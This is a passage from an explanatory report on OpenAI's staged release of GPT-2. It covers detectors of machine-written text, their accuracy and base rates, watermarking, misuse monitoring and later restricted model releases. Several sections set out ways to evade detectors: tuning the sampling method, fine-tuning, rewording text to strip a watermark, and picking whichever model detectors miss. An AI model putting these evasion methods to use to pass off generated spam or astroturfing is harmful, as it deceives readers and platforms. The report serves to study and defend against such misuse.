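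The machine-written texts that most convinced the students came from Heliograf, a Washington Post program that writes reports on local sports and elections. Without the colours, students trusted 69% of Heliograf's texts and 51% of GPT-2's. A program much simpler than GPT-2 can pass as human if it sticks to a routine subject.

### Fooling people and fooling software

Ippolito and colleagues also trained software to recognise the same kinds of text, and found that the sampling method affected people and software in opposite ways.

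| How GPT-2 picked its words | Correct: students | Correct: software |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, from the 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, from the most likely 96% | 77% | 81% |
| From all words, in proportion to their probability | 71% | 79% |

With top-k sampling limited to the 40 most likely words at each step, GPT-2 rarely writes anything absurd, so readers find little to object to. But it also uses too few rare words, which software can easily detect by counting. Sampling from all words corrects the word counts but occasionally produces a bizarre choice that people notice.

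The best way to sample text from GPT-2 would have depended on whom an abuser wanted to fool. The owner of a link farm mainly needed to fool the search engine, so sampling from all words would have been the better choice. Someone faking reviews or comments would have had to fool both the website's software and its readers.

### Three kinds of detector

Solaiman and colleagues divide detectors into three kinds. The simplest learns which words and pairs of words are more common in generated text than in human text, much as a Bayesian spam filter does with spam. OpenAI tested one on an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When GPT-2 sampled from all words, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, whose choice of words was evidently closer to people's. With top-k sampling, the figures were 97% and 93%.

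Another kind needs no examples of generated text. It uses an existing language model to calculate how probable a text is, for instance by averaging over its $n$ words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

A high score means that the text consists mostly of likely words, which suggests that a model wrote it. GLTR relies on the same idea but leaves the judgment to a person. OpenAI used the largest GPT-2 to score top-k text by its total probability and was right 83% to 85% of the time, less often than when it counted words. Researchers still use scoring by probability for comparison. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes it as the simplest of its detectors.

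The most accurate detectors are language models fine-tuned to classify text. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a Facebook model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and the resulting detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Bahri and colleagues later tried this detector on web pages.

The accuracy of such a detector depends heavily on the examples used in training. OpenAI trained versions of it on text from the largest GPT-2 and tested them on other text from the same model:

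| Sampling method in training | Tested on all words | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 50% | 99% | 73% |
| Nucleus | 94% | 96% | 96% |

A detector trained on text generated with top-k sampling was almost perfect, but its accuracy fell to chance when the writer changed one setting. Training on text generated with nucleus sampling avoided most of this problem. Detectors trained on a large model's text also worked on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text were less accurate on text from larger ones. Someone with access only to the small GPT-2 would therefore have built a weaker detector for the large model's text.

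### Why short texts are harder

Zellers and colleagues give a simple argument for why length matters. Nucleus sampling at 96% never picks a word from the least likely 4%. If people's words follow the model's probabilities, a person avoids that 4% throughout a text of $n$ words with probability

$$0.96^n$$

If each word a person writes had an independent 4% chance of being one the model finds unlikely, the chance of a text containing no unlikely words would be 44% for 20 words, 1.7% for 100 words and 0.03% for 200 words. A 200-word text with no unlikely words is therefore very suspicious, while a 20-word one is normal. Real detectors don't know the settings used to generate a text or the exact word probabilities, but they also get more evidence from longer texts. OpenAI's detector passed 90% accuracy at around 70 words, and many reviews and most tweets are shorter than that.

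### Grover as a detector

Zellers and colleagues tested how well Grover and other detectors could recognise articles that Grover had written. They trained each detector on 5,000 of these articles, along with real news. According to their summary, Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models. They concluded that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, and gave this as a reason to publish it.

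Much of Grover's lead came from its size, however. The version that reached 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest rivals had about 350 million. A Grover detector of roughly the rivals' size scored 79.5% on articles by the largest Grover, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for Google's BERT. Grover still led by nine points in that comparison, but OpenAI found the opposite with GPT-2's text, which RoBERTa detected better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. Grover's result is good evidence that large detectors help, but weaker evidence that a detector has to be the same kind of model as the generator.

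Assuming 5,000 training articles is also generous. A platform might collect that many after blocking a large propaganda site, but it won't have them when a new campaign starts. With very few examples from the largest Grover, detection accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%.

### Evading a detector

An abuser can also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and still used the original model to detect the fine-tuned version's output, accuracy fell to 76%.

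The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four extremist ideologies and found that the model's output mostly kept to each ideology's vocabulary and positions. Some samples contradicted themselves, but the researchers thought the output was consistent enough to be useful as propaganda. Fine-tuning also tended to make the text seem more human. In a small test, Grover failed to identify most of these texts as machine-written, although it had done much better with ordinary GPT-2 output.

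However, Grover almost never flagged human writing in this test. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that with so few false alarms, even a detector that catches only 1% or 2% of an operation's posts can be useful. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in a thousand but flags 15 of a network's 1,000 posts, that is 15 times as many as expected from human writers, and very unlikely to be chance. This can help expose a bot network that posts for months, once somebody has worked out which accounts belong together, but it doesn't help with a single phishing email.

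### Why 95% was not enough

OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time on a test with equal amounts of human and machine-written text. When machine-written text is rare, a detector with that accuracy can flag more human text than machine text. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 950 of the machine-written comments, but it would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 written by people.

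In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is machine-written and the detector has accuracy $a$ on both kinds, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

| Accuracy on both kinds | Fake comments flagged | Real comments flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

With the 95% detector, five out of six comments the agency threw out would be from real people. This explains why OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a detector in actual use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It estimated that the detection methods of the time had accuracies in the low to mid 90s.

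The same detector's flags are much more often correct where most of the text is fake. In Weiss's Idaho consultation, 1,001 of the 1,810 comments came from GPT-2. At 95% accuracy, a detector would have flagged about 951 of them and only about 40 of the real comments. Weiss had fine-tuned his model on similar comments, though, so the accuracy would probably have been lower. An agency also can't know in advance whether 1% or 55% of its comments are fake.

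Overall accuracy can also mislead because an operator can set a detector to flag only the clearest cases. Such a detector might catch only 500 of the 1,000 fakes but wrongly flag just one real comment in 10,000, or about 10 in all. It would miss ten times as many fakes as the 95% detector, but an agency could act on its results far more safely.

### Why platforms rely on metadata

There is a limit to what any detector can do with text alone. If people write a text $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and a model writes it with probability $Q(x)$, the best possible accuracy on an even mix of the two is

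$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The closer a model's text gets to human writing, the less reliably even the best possible detector can tell them apart. If the two were identical, it could only guess. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected metadata to remain central to fighting abuse, however well people or software could recognise generated text.

Besides the login times and locations that AI Village had mentioned, metadata includes how long someone took to write a message, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. An account that posts 300 words four seconds after opening a page looks automated, however well written the words are. The same signals expose paid posters and bots that copy text from a template, so platforms were using them long before GPT-2. OpenAI found that Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all emphasised such signals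 when they described their work against abuse.

Metadata also comes closer to what a platform wants to know. A perfect text detector would flag an honest person who had a model write their comment and miss someone who writes every word for forty fake accounts. Solaiman and colleagues thought metadata showed that cheaper text alone wouldn't be enough for widespread abuse, but they didn't expect metadata to solve the problem.

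### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tried again in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, with a classifier meant to recognise text from many different models. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Among the 100,000 comments in the example above, it would have flagged 260 fakes and 8,910 real comments. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

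Detectors have improved greatly since then. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and general-purpose models that were simply asked who had written a text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. At Gemini's rates, an agency would catch 970 of the 1,000 fake comments and wrongly flag about ten real ones. That meets OpenAI's 2019 standard for false alarms, though not for missed fakes.

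A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent test of that product. The texts averaged 751 words, far longer than a typical review or comment. Text that a person had drafted and a model had rewritten or polished was harder to detect, and the best general-purpose models recognised about 80% of it.

In 2019 OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew. Better models have also been better detectors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o (2024) judged 55% of texts correctly, GPT-5.2 (2025) judged 75% correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 judged 94% correctly. Checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27, which even a small agency could afford.

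Other studies also find few false alarms, at least for the leading products. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT and a set of recent machine-written ones. Neither made a mistake, but 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT, though GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

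Detectors differ more in how much AI-generated text they miss than in how much human text they wrongly flag. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Pangram had the highest average score, 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles that an older version of Pangram had already classified. The two agreed on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram considered human, but on only 392 of the 500 it considered AI-generated. Such results are a useful check on companies' own accuracy claims, which *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero.

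### New models and old detectors

The most worrying independent result is that a detector can miss most of the text written by a newly released model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from them. Nakajima and Mizuno sent 400 rewrites per model to the detector Pangram, along with 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

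Pangram has since replaced the tested version. The abstracts were also short and their content came from people, so they were harder to recognise than a fully generated article. But an astroturfing campaign would do something similar if it had a model turn one list of talking points into thousands of comments. The campaign could also try several models and choose the one whose text detectors miss most often.

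Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. The drop coincided with a large change in vocabulary between the two models. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged one in eight human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector was one of four free detectors that missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites.

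### Skilled readers

*Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of the subject, reports that untrained people did no better than chance at recognising text from GPT-3. Practice makes a large difference, however. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, who also worked on the study by Desai and colleagues, tested people who often use language models for their own writing. The majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one of 300 articles. People who rarely used such models did little better than chance.

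This result is more hopeful than the 71% that students managed with GPT-2 text in 2019. These experts had seen a lot of machine-written text and knew the words and patterns common in it. But they read whole articles carefully, and no website can have five experts read every review. They are more useful for checking a few suspicious texts that software or metadata has already flagged.

### Watermarking

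A company can also make its model's text easier to recognise from the start. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple method in 2023. Before each word, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to mark half of the vocabulary, then makes the marked words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the marked words. If a text of $n$ words contains $m$ of them, the test is

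$$z = \frac{m - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

About half the words in an ordinary text will be marked by chance. If 140 out of 200 words are marked, $z$ is 5.7, and only about one ordinary text in 100 million would have at least that many. A watermark can therefore easily meet OpenAI's 2019 standard for false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is known in advance. Short texts are again a problem, because 14 marked words out of 20 is the same share, but about one ordinary text in 17 would have at least as many.

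Google has added a watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. It identifies only text from models whose makers use it, and rewording the text with another model can remove it. SynthID adds the watermark as the model chooses each word. Anyone with a model's weights controls that step, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on such a watermark once it had published GPT-2.

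## How the staged release was carried out

OpenAI published the four sizes of GPT-2 one at a time between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. Once people had downloaded a model's weights, OpenAI could not add a safeguard or take the model back, so it could only decide when to release each size and what to publish with it.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Published with it |
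|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far, a model legal agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector, the final report |

### February: an experiment

In February OpenAI withheld the training text, the training code and the weights of the larger models. Anyone who wanted to build their own version therefore had to collect millions of web pages and write a training program.

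OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason and called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, note that the analogy with AI is not exact, since few software flaws are as widespread as the problems that synthetic media could cause. GPT-2 also had no equivalent of the software maker, because no company could send out an update that protected hotel guests or government officials from fake text.

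OpenAI wasn't sure it had made the right decision, and it knew some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. According to the digital rights group EFF, OpenAI had let some journalists use the full model before the announcement.

### May: "staged release"

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published the medium model. It defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". Between steps, people could examine the models, discuss their effects on society and study the impact of the previous release.

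OpenAI worked out the staged release as it went along. When it published the small model in February, it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and didn't say that it would publish anything larger. Solaiman and colleagues later described the February publication as part of a staged release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) instead describes the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's position, which fits the February post better.

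OpenAI thought the medium model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest. It also believed that many groups could already train something equally good. It listed the factors it had considered:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model,
- how much of the work people still had to do,
- how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon,
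- evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about use that nobody could observe,
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the Amazon review generator,
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes, and
- the views of experts and of people the model might affect.

OpenAI didn't explain how much each factor counted or what finding would stop the next release, and it admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them. A simple formula helps to show how they fit together. Suppose misuse of a model would do harm $h$ each month and honest uses would bring benefit $b$. If OpenAI waits $T$ months, and people use that time to prepare defences that later prevent harm $S$, then

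$$\text{net gain from waiting} = (h - b)\,T + S$$

If honest uses do more good than misuse does harm, the first term is negative, and waiting makes sense only if $S$ is large. The case for waiting is also weaker if others are likely to copy the model. If another group will publish an equivalent model in two months, defenders gain at most two months to prepare. Nobody could quantify these quantities in 2019, but by this formula a delay without any research on defences would have been hard to justify.

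### Samples instead of the model

The dataset OpenAI published in May let people do some of this research without the larger models. It contained about two million samples from the four models, with and without top-k sampling. OpenAI included part of the training text so researchers could compare the samples with human writing. Anyone could test a detector on text from the largest GPT-2, although only OpenAI and its partners could run that model.

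The dataset didn't cover other sampling methods or fine-tuned models, so researchers needed access to the larger models themselves to study these.

### Four partners and their contract

OpenAI began sharing the two unpublished models with partners in May, and in August it named four:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people.
- The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could misuse GPT-2.
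- The University of Oregon developed tests for biases in its output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors work after fine-tuning.

None of the partners studied commercial spam or search rankings, so their results on readers and detectors apply to those misuses only indirectly.

Partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, a secure way to generate text from it, or both. According to OpenAI's published summary of the agreement's main terms, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited.

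These terms required a university to accept a lot of legal risk and gave OpenAI a veto over research about its own product. OpenAI's report had 15 authors, five of them from the partner projects at Cornell and Middlebury. There is no sign that OpenAI used the veto to hide unfavorable results, since the report includes Middlebury's finding that fine-tuning makes detection much harder. Still, the partners' work was a collaboration with OpenAI rather than an independent audit.

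More partners would have meant more research but also more chances for someone to leak or steal the model. If each partner has an independent chance $p$ of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of $n$ partners does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 4% for four partners and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an example, but leaks have happened. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before it published the weights. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that someone leaked them after 12 days.

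### Three tiers of attacker

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had published. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and spoke with security experts and with policymakers in defence and intelligence. OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources.

Solaiman and colleagues illustrate the lowest tier (curious or ideologically driven amateurs) with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Trolls fed it offensive messages until it repeated them, and Microsoft took it down. GPT-2 doesn't learn from its users, but they can still prompt it to produce abuse.

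The makers of web spam tools belong to the middle tier, whose members can program moderately well. By August, people had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and the chat service Discord and shared the code openly. OpenAI thought turning such bots into a working malicious operation would be slow, so it saw little immediate risk.

This tier matters most for spam, search manipulation and fake comments, because one competent programmer can sell a tool to thousands of people who couldn't have written it. Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to eventually offer an easy public service for generating text in bulk. They compared such a service to an app for making fake videos and a program that let unskilled people help knock websites offline. They called it a substantial threat but couldn't predict when it would arrive. It did arrive, although the service that made machine-written spam common was probably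 OpenAI's own ChatGPT, a general product rather than a tool built for spammers.

The highest tier consists of state-sponsored hackers and similar groups, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats. OpenAI considered them the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They are also the hardest to observe. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them, and it relied on outside research partners and on the governments and companies that specialise in tracking them.

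### What OpenAI saw and what it couldn't see

OpenAI found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code for either and no working operation. A few people had publicly announced plans. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the early interest to the press coverage in February.

The announcement had probably caused some of this interest, but the people it attracted were mostly not capable of doing much, and they soon lost interest.

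How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice real misuse. Call that chance $s$. If OpenAI saw nothing, and assuming that it raised no false alarms, then

$$\frac{P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{nothing seen})}{P(\text{no misuse} \mid \text{nothing seen})} = (1-s) \times \frac{P(\text{misuse})}{P(\text{no misuse})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI would notice 80% of amateurs' misuse projects, because amateurs talk freely, but only 5% of state operations. Seeing none would then cut the odds of amateur misuse to a fifth but barely change the odds of state misuse. OpenAI drew a similar distinction. It concluded that lower-tier actors were a less immediate threat than it had thought, but wrote that it could not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

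The method also had a gap in the middle tier. OpenAI treated public discussion as an early sign of private work, which makes sense for people who need help or want to advertise a tool. But a web spammer who could already program had no reason to tell a forum that GPT-2 had written his pages. He and his pages would have been visible mainly to search engines.

OpenAI also couldn't observe misuse of a model it hadn't published, so it had to infer the risk of each size from what people did with smaller ones. That works only if the larger model is just somewhat better at the same things. If a model becomes useful to spammers only above a certain quality, OpenAI could not have predicted that from a year of little misuse of smaller models.

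### August and November: the last two releases

MIT Technology Review reported that the lack of malicious use and the number of good uses persuaded OpenAI to publish the 774-million-parameter model in August. Programmers had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and Grammarly had used the model in research on correcting grammar. Others were experimenting with it in chatbots, games and systems that answer medical questions.

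OpenAI's other findings at the time hardly supported a larger release. Readers found GPT-2's news stories almost as credible as real ones, and detectors of generated text were not accurate enough. OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It planned to publish the full model in a few months but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

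In November OpenAI published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It thought the weights would help people working on detection. It also pointed to Cornell's finding that readers rated the largest model's stories only slightly more credible than those of the version already available.

Comparing each model with the previous version is a reasonable way to judge how much harm one more release can add. It is weaker as a general rule for publishing models, because many small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase looking like a reason to stop. In Cornell's ratings, the total increase from the medium model to the largest was over four times the increase in the last step. A developer who wanted to avoid this problem would have to choose a stopping point before the first release.

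Solaiman and colleagues also argued that secrecy no longer worked, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and published smaller versions, so a motivated group could build the larger ones. Other organisations had published larger language models since August. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By the autumn, the delay served more as practice than as protection against misuse. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed.

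Even then, OpenAI did not publish everything. Its timeline of the release lists all four sets of weights but only a portion of the training text.

### Problems OpenAI admitted

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each partnership took extensive negotiation, and they concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggested vetting an organisation once and then giving it access to several models under the same terms, as is done with some genetic data. They also worried that sharing models privately could put researchers without much computing power at a disadvantage.

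There was also no agreed way to compare the risks of two models. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2 was trained on more varied text and might have been easier to misuse for other purposes. Solaiman and colleagues suggested considering, among other things, how much time and skill it takes to produce a given amount and quality of text with and without a model. This is a sensible measure because it shows how much effort the model would save an abuser. Weiss's Idaho test roughly illustrates how to apply it. He had to read about two generated comments for each one he used, which is much less work than writing a thousand himself.

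Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had no idea how soon other laboratories would build similar systems. Afterwards, it mostly couldn't find out how far attempts to copy the model had got, though by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded. These conversations were awkward because they involved companies' unpublished systems, and OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact.

Some organisations took a similar approach. Grover's developers initially held back their largest versions and gave other researchers early access. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only the 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. The stage OpenAI had reached thus served as an informal limit for AI21 Labs, though other companies had no obligation to follow it.

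### The search for common rules

In early March 2019 OpenAI held a dinner on the subject with the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together AI companies and other groups. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough with its code, training data and finished model. According to Leibowicz and colleagues, one of the invented breakthroughs was software that finds security flaws automatically. Seven years later Anthropic restricted a model because it could do this.

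The guests doubted that one organisation could keep a result from coming out, and thought it more realistic to discuss how people could use a delay of a few months. Many thought it would be easier to prevent harm while planning a project than after finishing it. In a survey of 20 researchers, one group thought openness was nearly always best, another favoured a review before publication, and another preferred sharing within trusted circles. The groups agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

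Researchers had not agreed on any firm rules by the end of 2019, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI had started a joint project that June. Workshops followed in May 2020, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) draws on them.

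The project led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It recommends that researchers write more about the possible consequences of their work, their managers look for problems earlier, and conferences and journals review risky papers separately. These suggestions are reasonable for people who want to publish papers, but a conference can't stop a company from selling access to a model, as OpenAI was already doing when the recommendations came out.

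### GPT-3 as a service

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 only through its own computers (OpenAI, 2020). Customers sent in text and received a continuation, but they never had the model's weights. OpenAI said that it needed the income, that most organisations couldn't have run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way. It began with a limited group of customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and ended access for uses such as spam and astroturfing.

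The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that gradual release never caught on and that companies instead added safeguards before releasing their models. That is true of publishing a model in successively larger sizes, but OpenAI did open GPT-3 to more and more users over time, and it dropped the waiting list only after more than a year. OpenAI could have reversed any of these steps, unlike the GPT-2 releases.

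Running a service also let OpenAI see misuse much better than watching forums had. By 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found misuses it had expected less, including spam for dubious medical products, which closely resembles the pharmacy spam that the Storm botnet was sending in 2008.

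OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had used long articles written by people. A trial showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to think that the greater risk might be short posts that draw attention to misleading content, which are closer to astroturfing than to fake news.

Even state-backed groups became easier to detect. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find and shut out state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. The most skilled groups may still avoid a service that records what they do, so some of their misuse could remain as hard to detect as it was in 2019.

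### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face and described the options for releasing a model as points on a scale.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Give the model prompts through the developer's own interface | Midjourney, an image generator |
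| Cloud-based | Connect their own programs to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine and reuse the training data and other parts | BLOOM |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale of openness because it is a schedule rather than a kind of access. In the summer of 2019, anyone could download the medium GPT-2, but only OpenAI and its partners had access to the largest version. The scale still makes clear that opening a model further lets outsiders study it more thoroughly and leaves a few companies with less power over it, but also gives the developer less control over misuse.

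Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, especially models with more than six billion parameters. They weren't necessarily following OpenAI's example. Large models had also become expensive to build and valuable to sell, which gave companies a commercial reason to keep the weights private even if they weren't worried about spam.

### Claude Mythos Preview

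In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger of hacking, as OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 seven years earlier over other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

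Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write a convincing page and inferred that someone might use such pages to deceive people. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws, which the software's developers could check. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts.

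A delay could also achieve more, because once a developer repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. Anthropic told developers about the flaws its model had found and waited for repairs before publishing the details, which is responsible disclosure in the original sense. In the earlier formula, $S$ was plainly large. Solaiman and colleagues had hoped, in part, that the public would use GPT-2's delay to become a little more sceptical of what it read, but that change is hard to measure and takes much longer than nine months.

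Anthropic gradually expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, separate programs look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Approved security organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

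The safeguards that redirect requests cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, but not spam, fake reviews or astroturfing. Anthropic has other protections against misuse, but companies now sell anyone with an account the ability to generate convincing text, which was the reason for OpenAI's caution in 2019.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could obey the order within a day, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 from people who had already downloaded it.

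In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include its most capable models and will include future ones. Solaiman and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 vetting partners once instead of negotiating over every model. Axios reports that OpenAI also vets security researchers for its more capable models, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. An organisation that a company turns down has to defend itself with weaker tools, so the fairness problem OpenAI noticed with four university partners is now much larger.

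## How soon others could build the same model

OpenAI could prevent others from using a model like the full GPT-2 only until someone else trained an equivalent. Such replication mainly required computing power and skill, since OpenAI's paper had described the model's design and how the team chose the training text.

### What a copy would cost

The day after the announcement, Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, estimated the computing bill. OpenAI had trained GPT, the predecessor, for a month on 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. OpenAI had presumably learned to train faster since then, but GPT-2 had probably also needed more passes through its text, and Howard assumed that these two changes cancelled out. That left ten times the work, or 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out servers with 8 GPUs for $7.34 an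 hour, so ten of them would cost

$$10 \times \$7.34 \times 24 \times 30 \approx \$52{,}800$$

Howard rounded this to $50,000 and thought trial and error might double it. Someone in less of a hurry could buy 8 gaming cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000, then train for ten months.

The guess was good. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the model, using 32 of Google's TPU processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He based this figure on a 2019 Reddit thread and the model's documentation, and it covers only the successful training run.

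Grover, the news-writing model, provides another check on the cost because its largest version has the same design and size as the largest GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues trained it for two weeks on 256 TPU cores, which Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient cost $35,000. At the hourly rate Karpathy used for each 8-core processor, it would have cost about $86,000, so the team probably paid well below the list price. Google sold computing time much more cheaply to customers who accepted interruptions.

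Howard expected that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to build the same model. He also thought that OpenAI had already revealed the hardest part by showing that such a model could be built.

### A student in Munich

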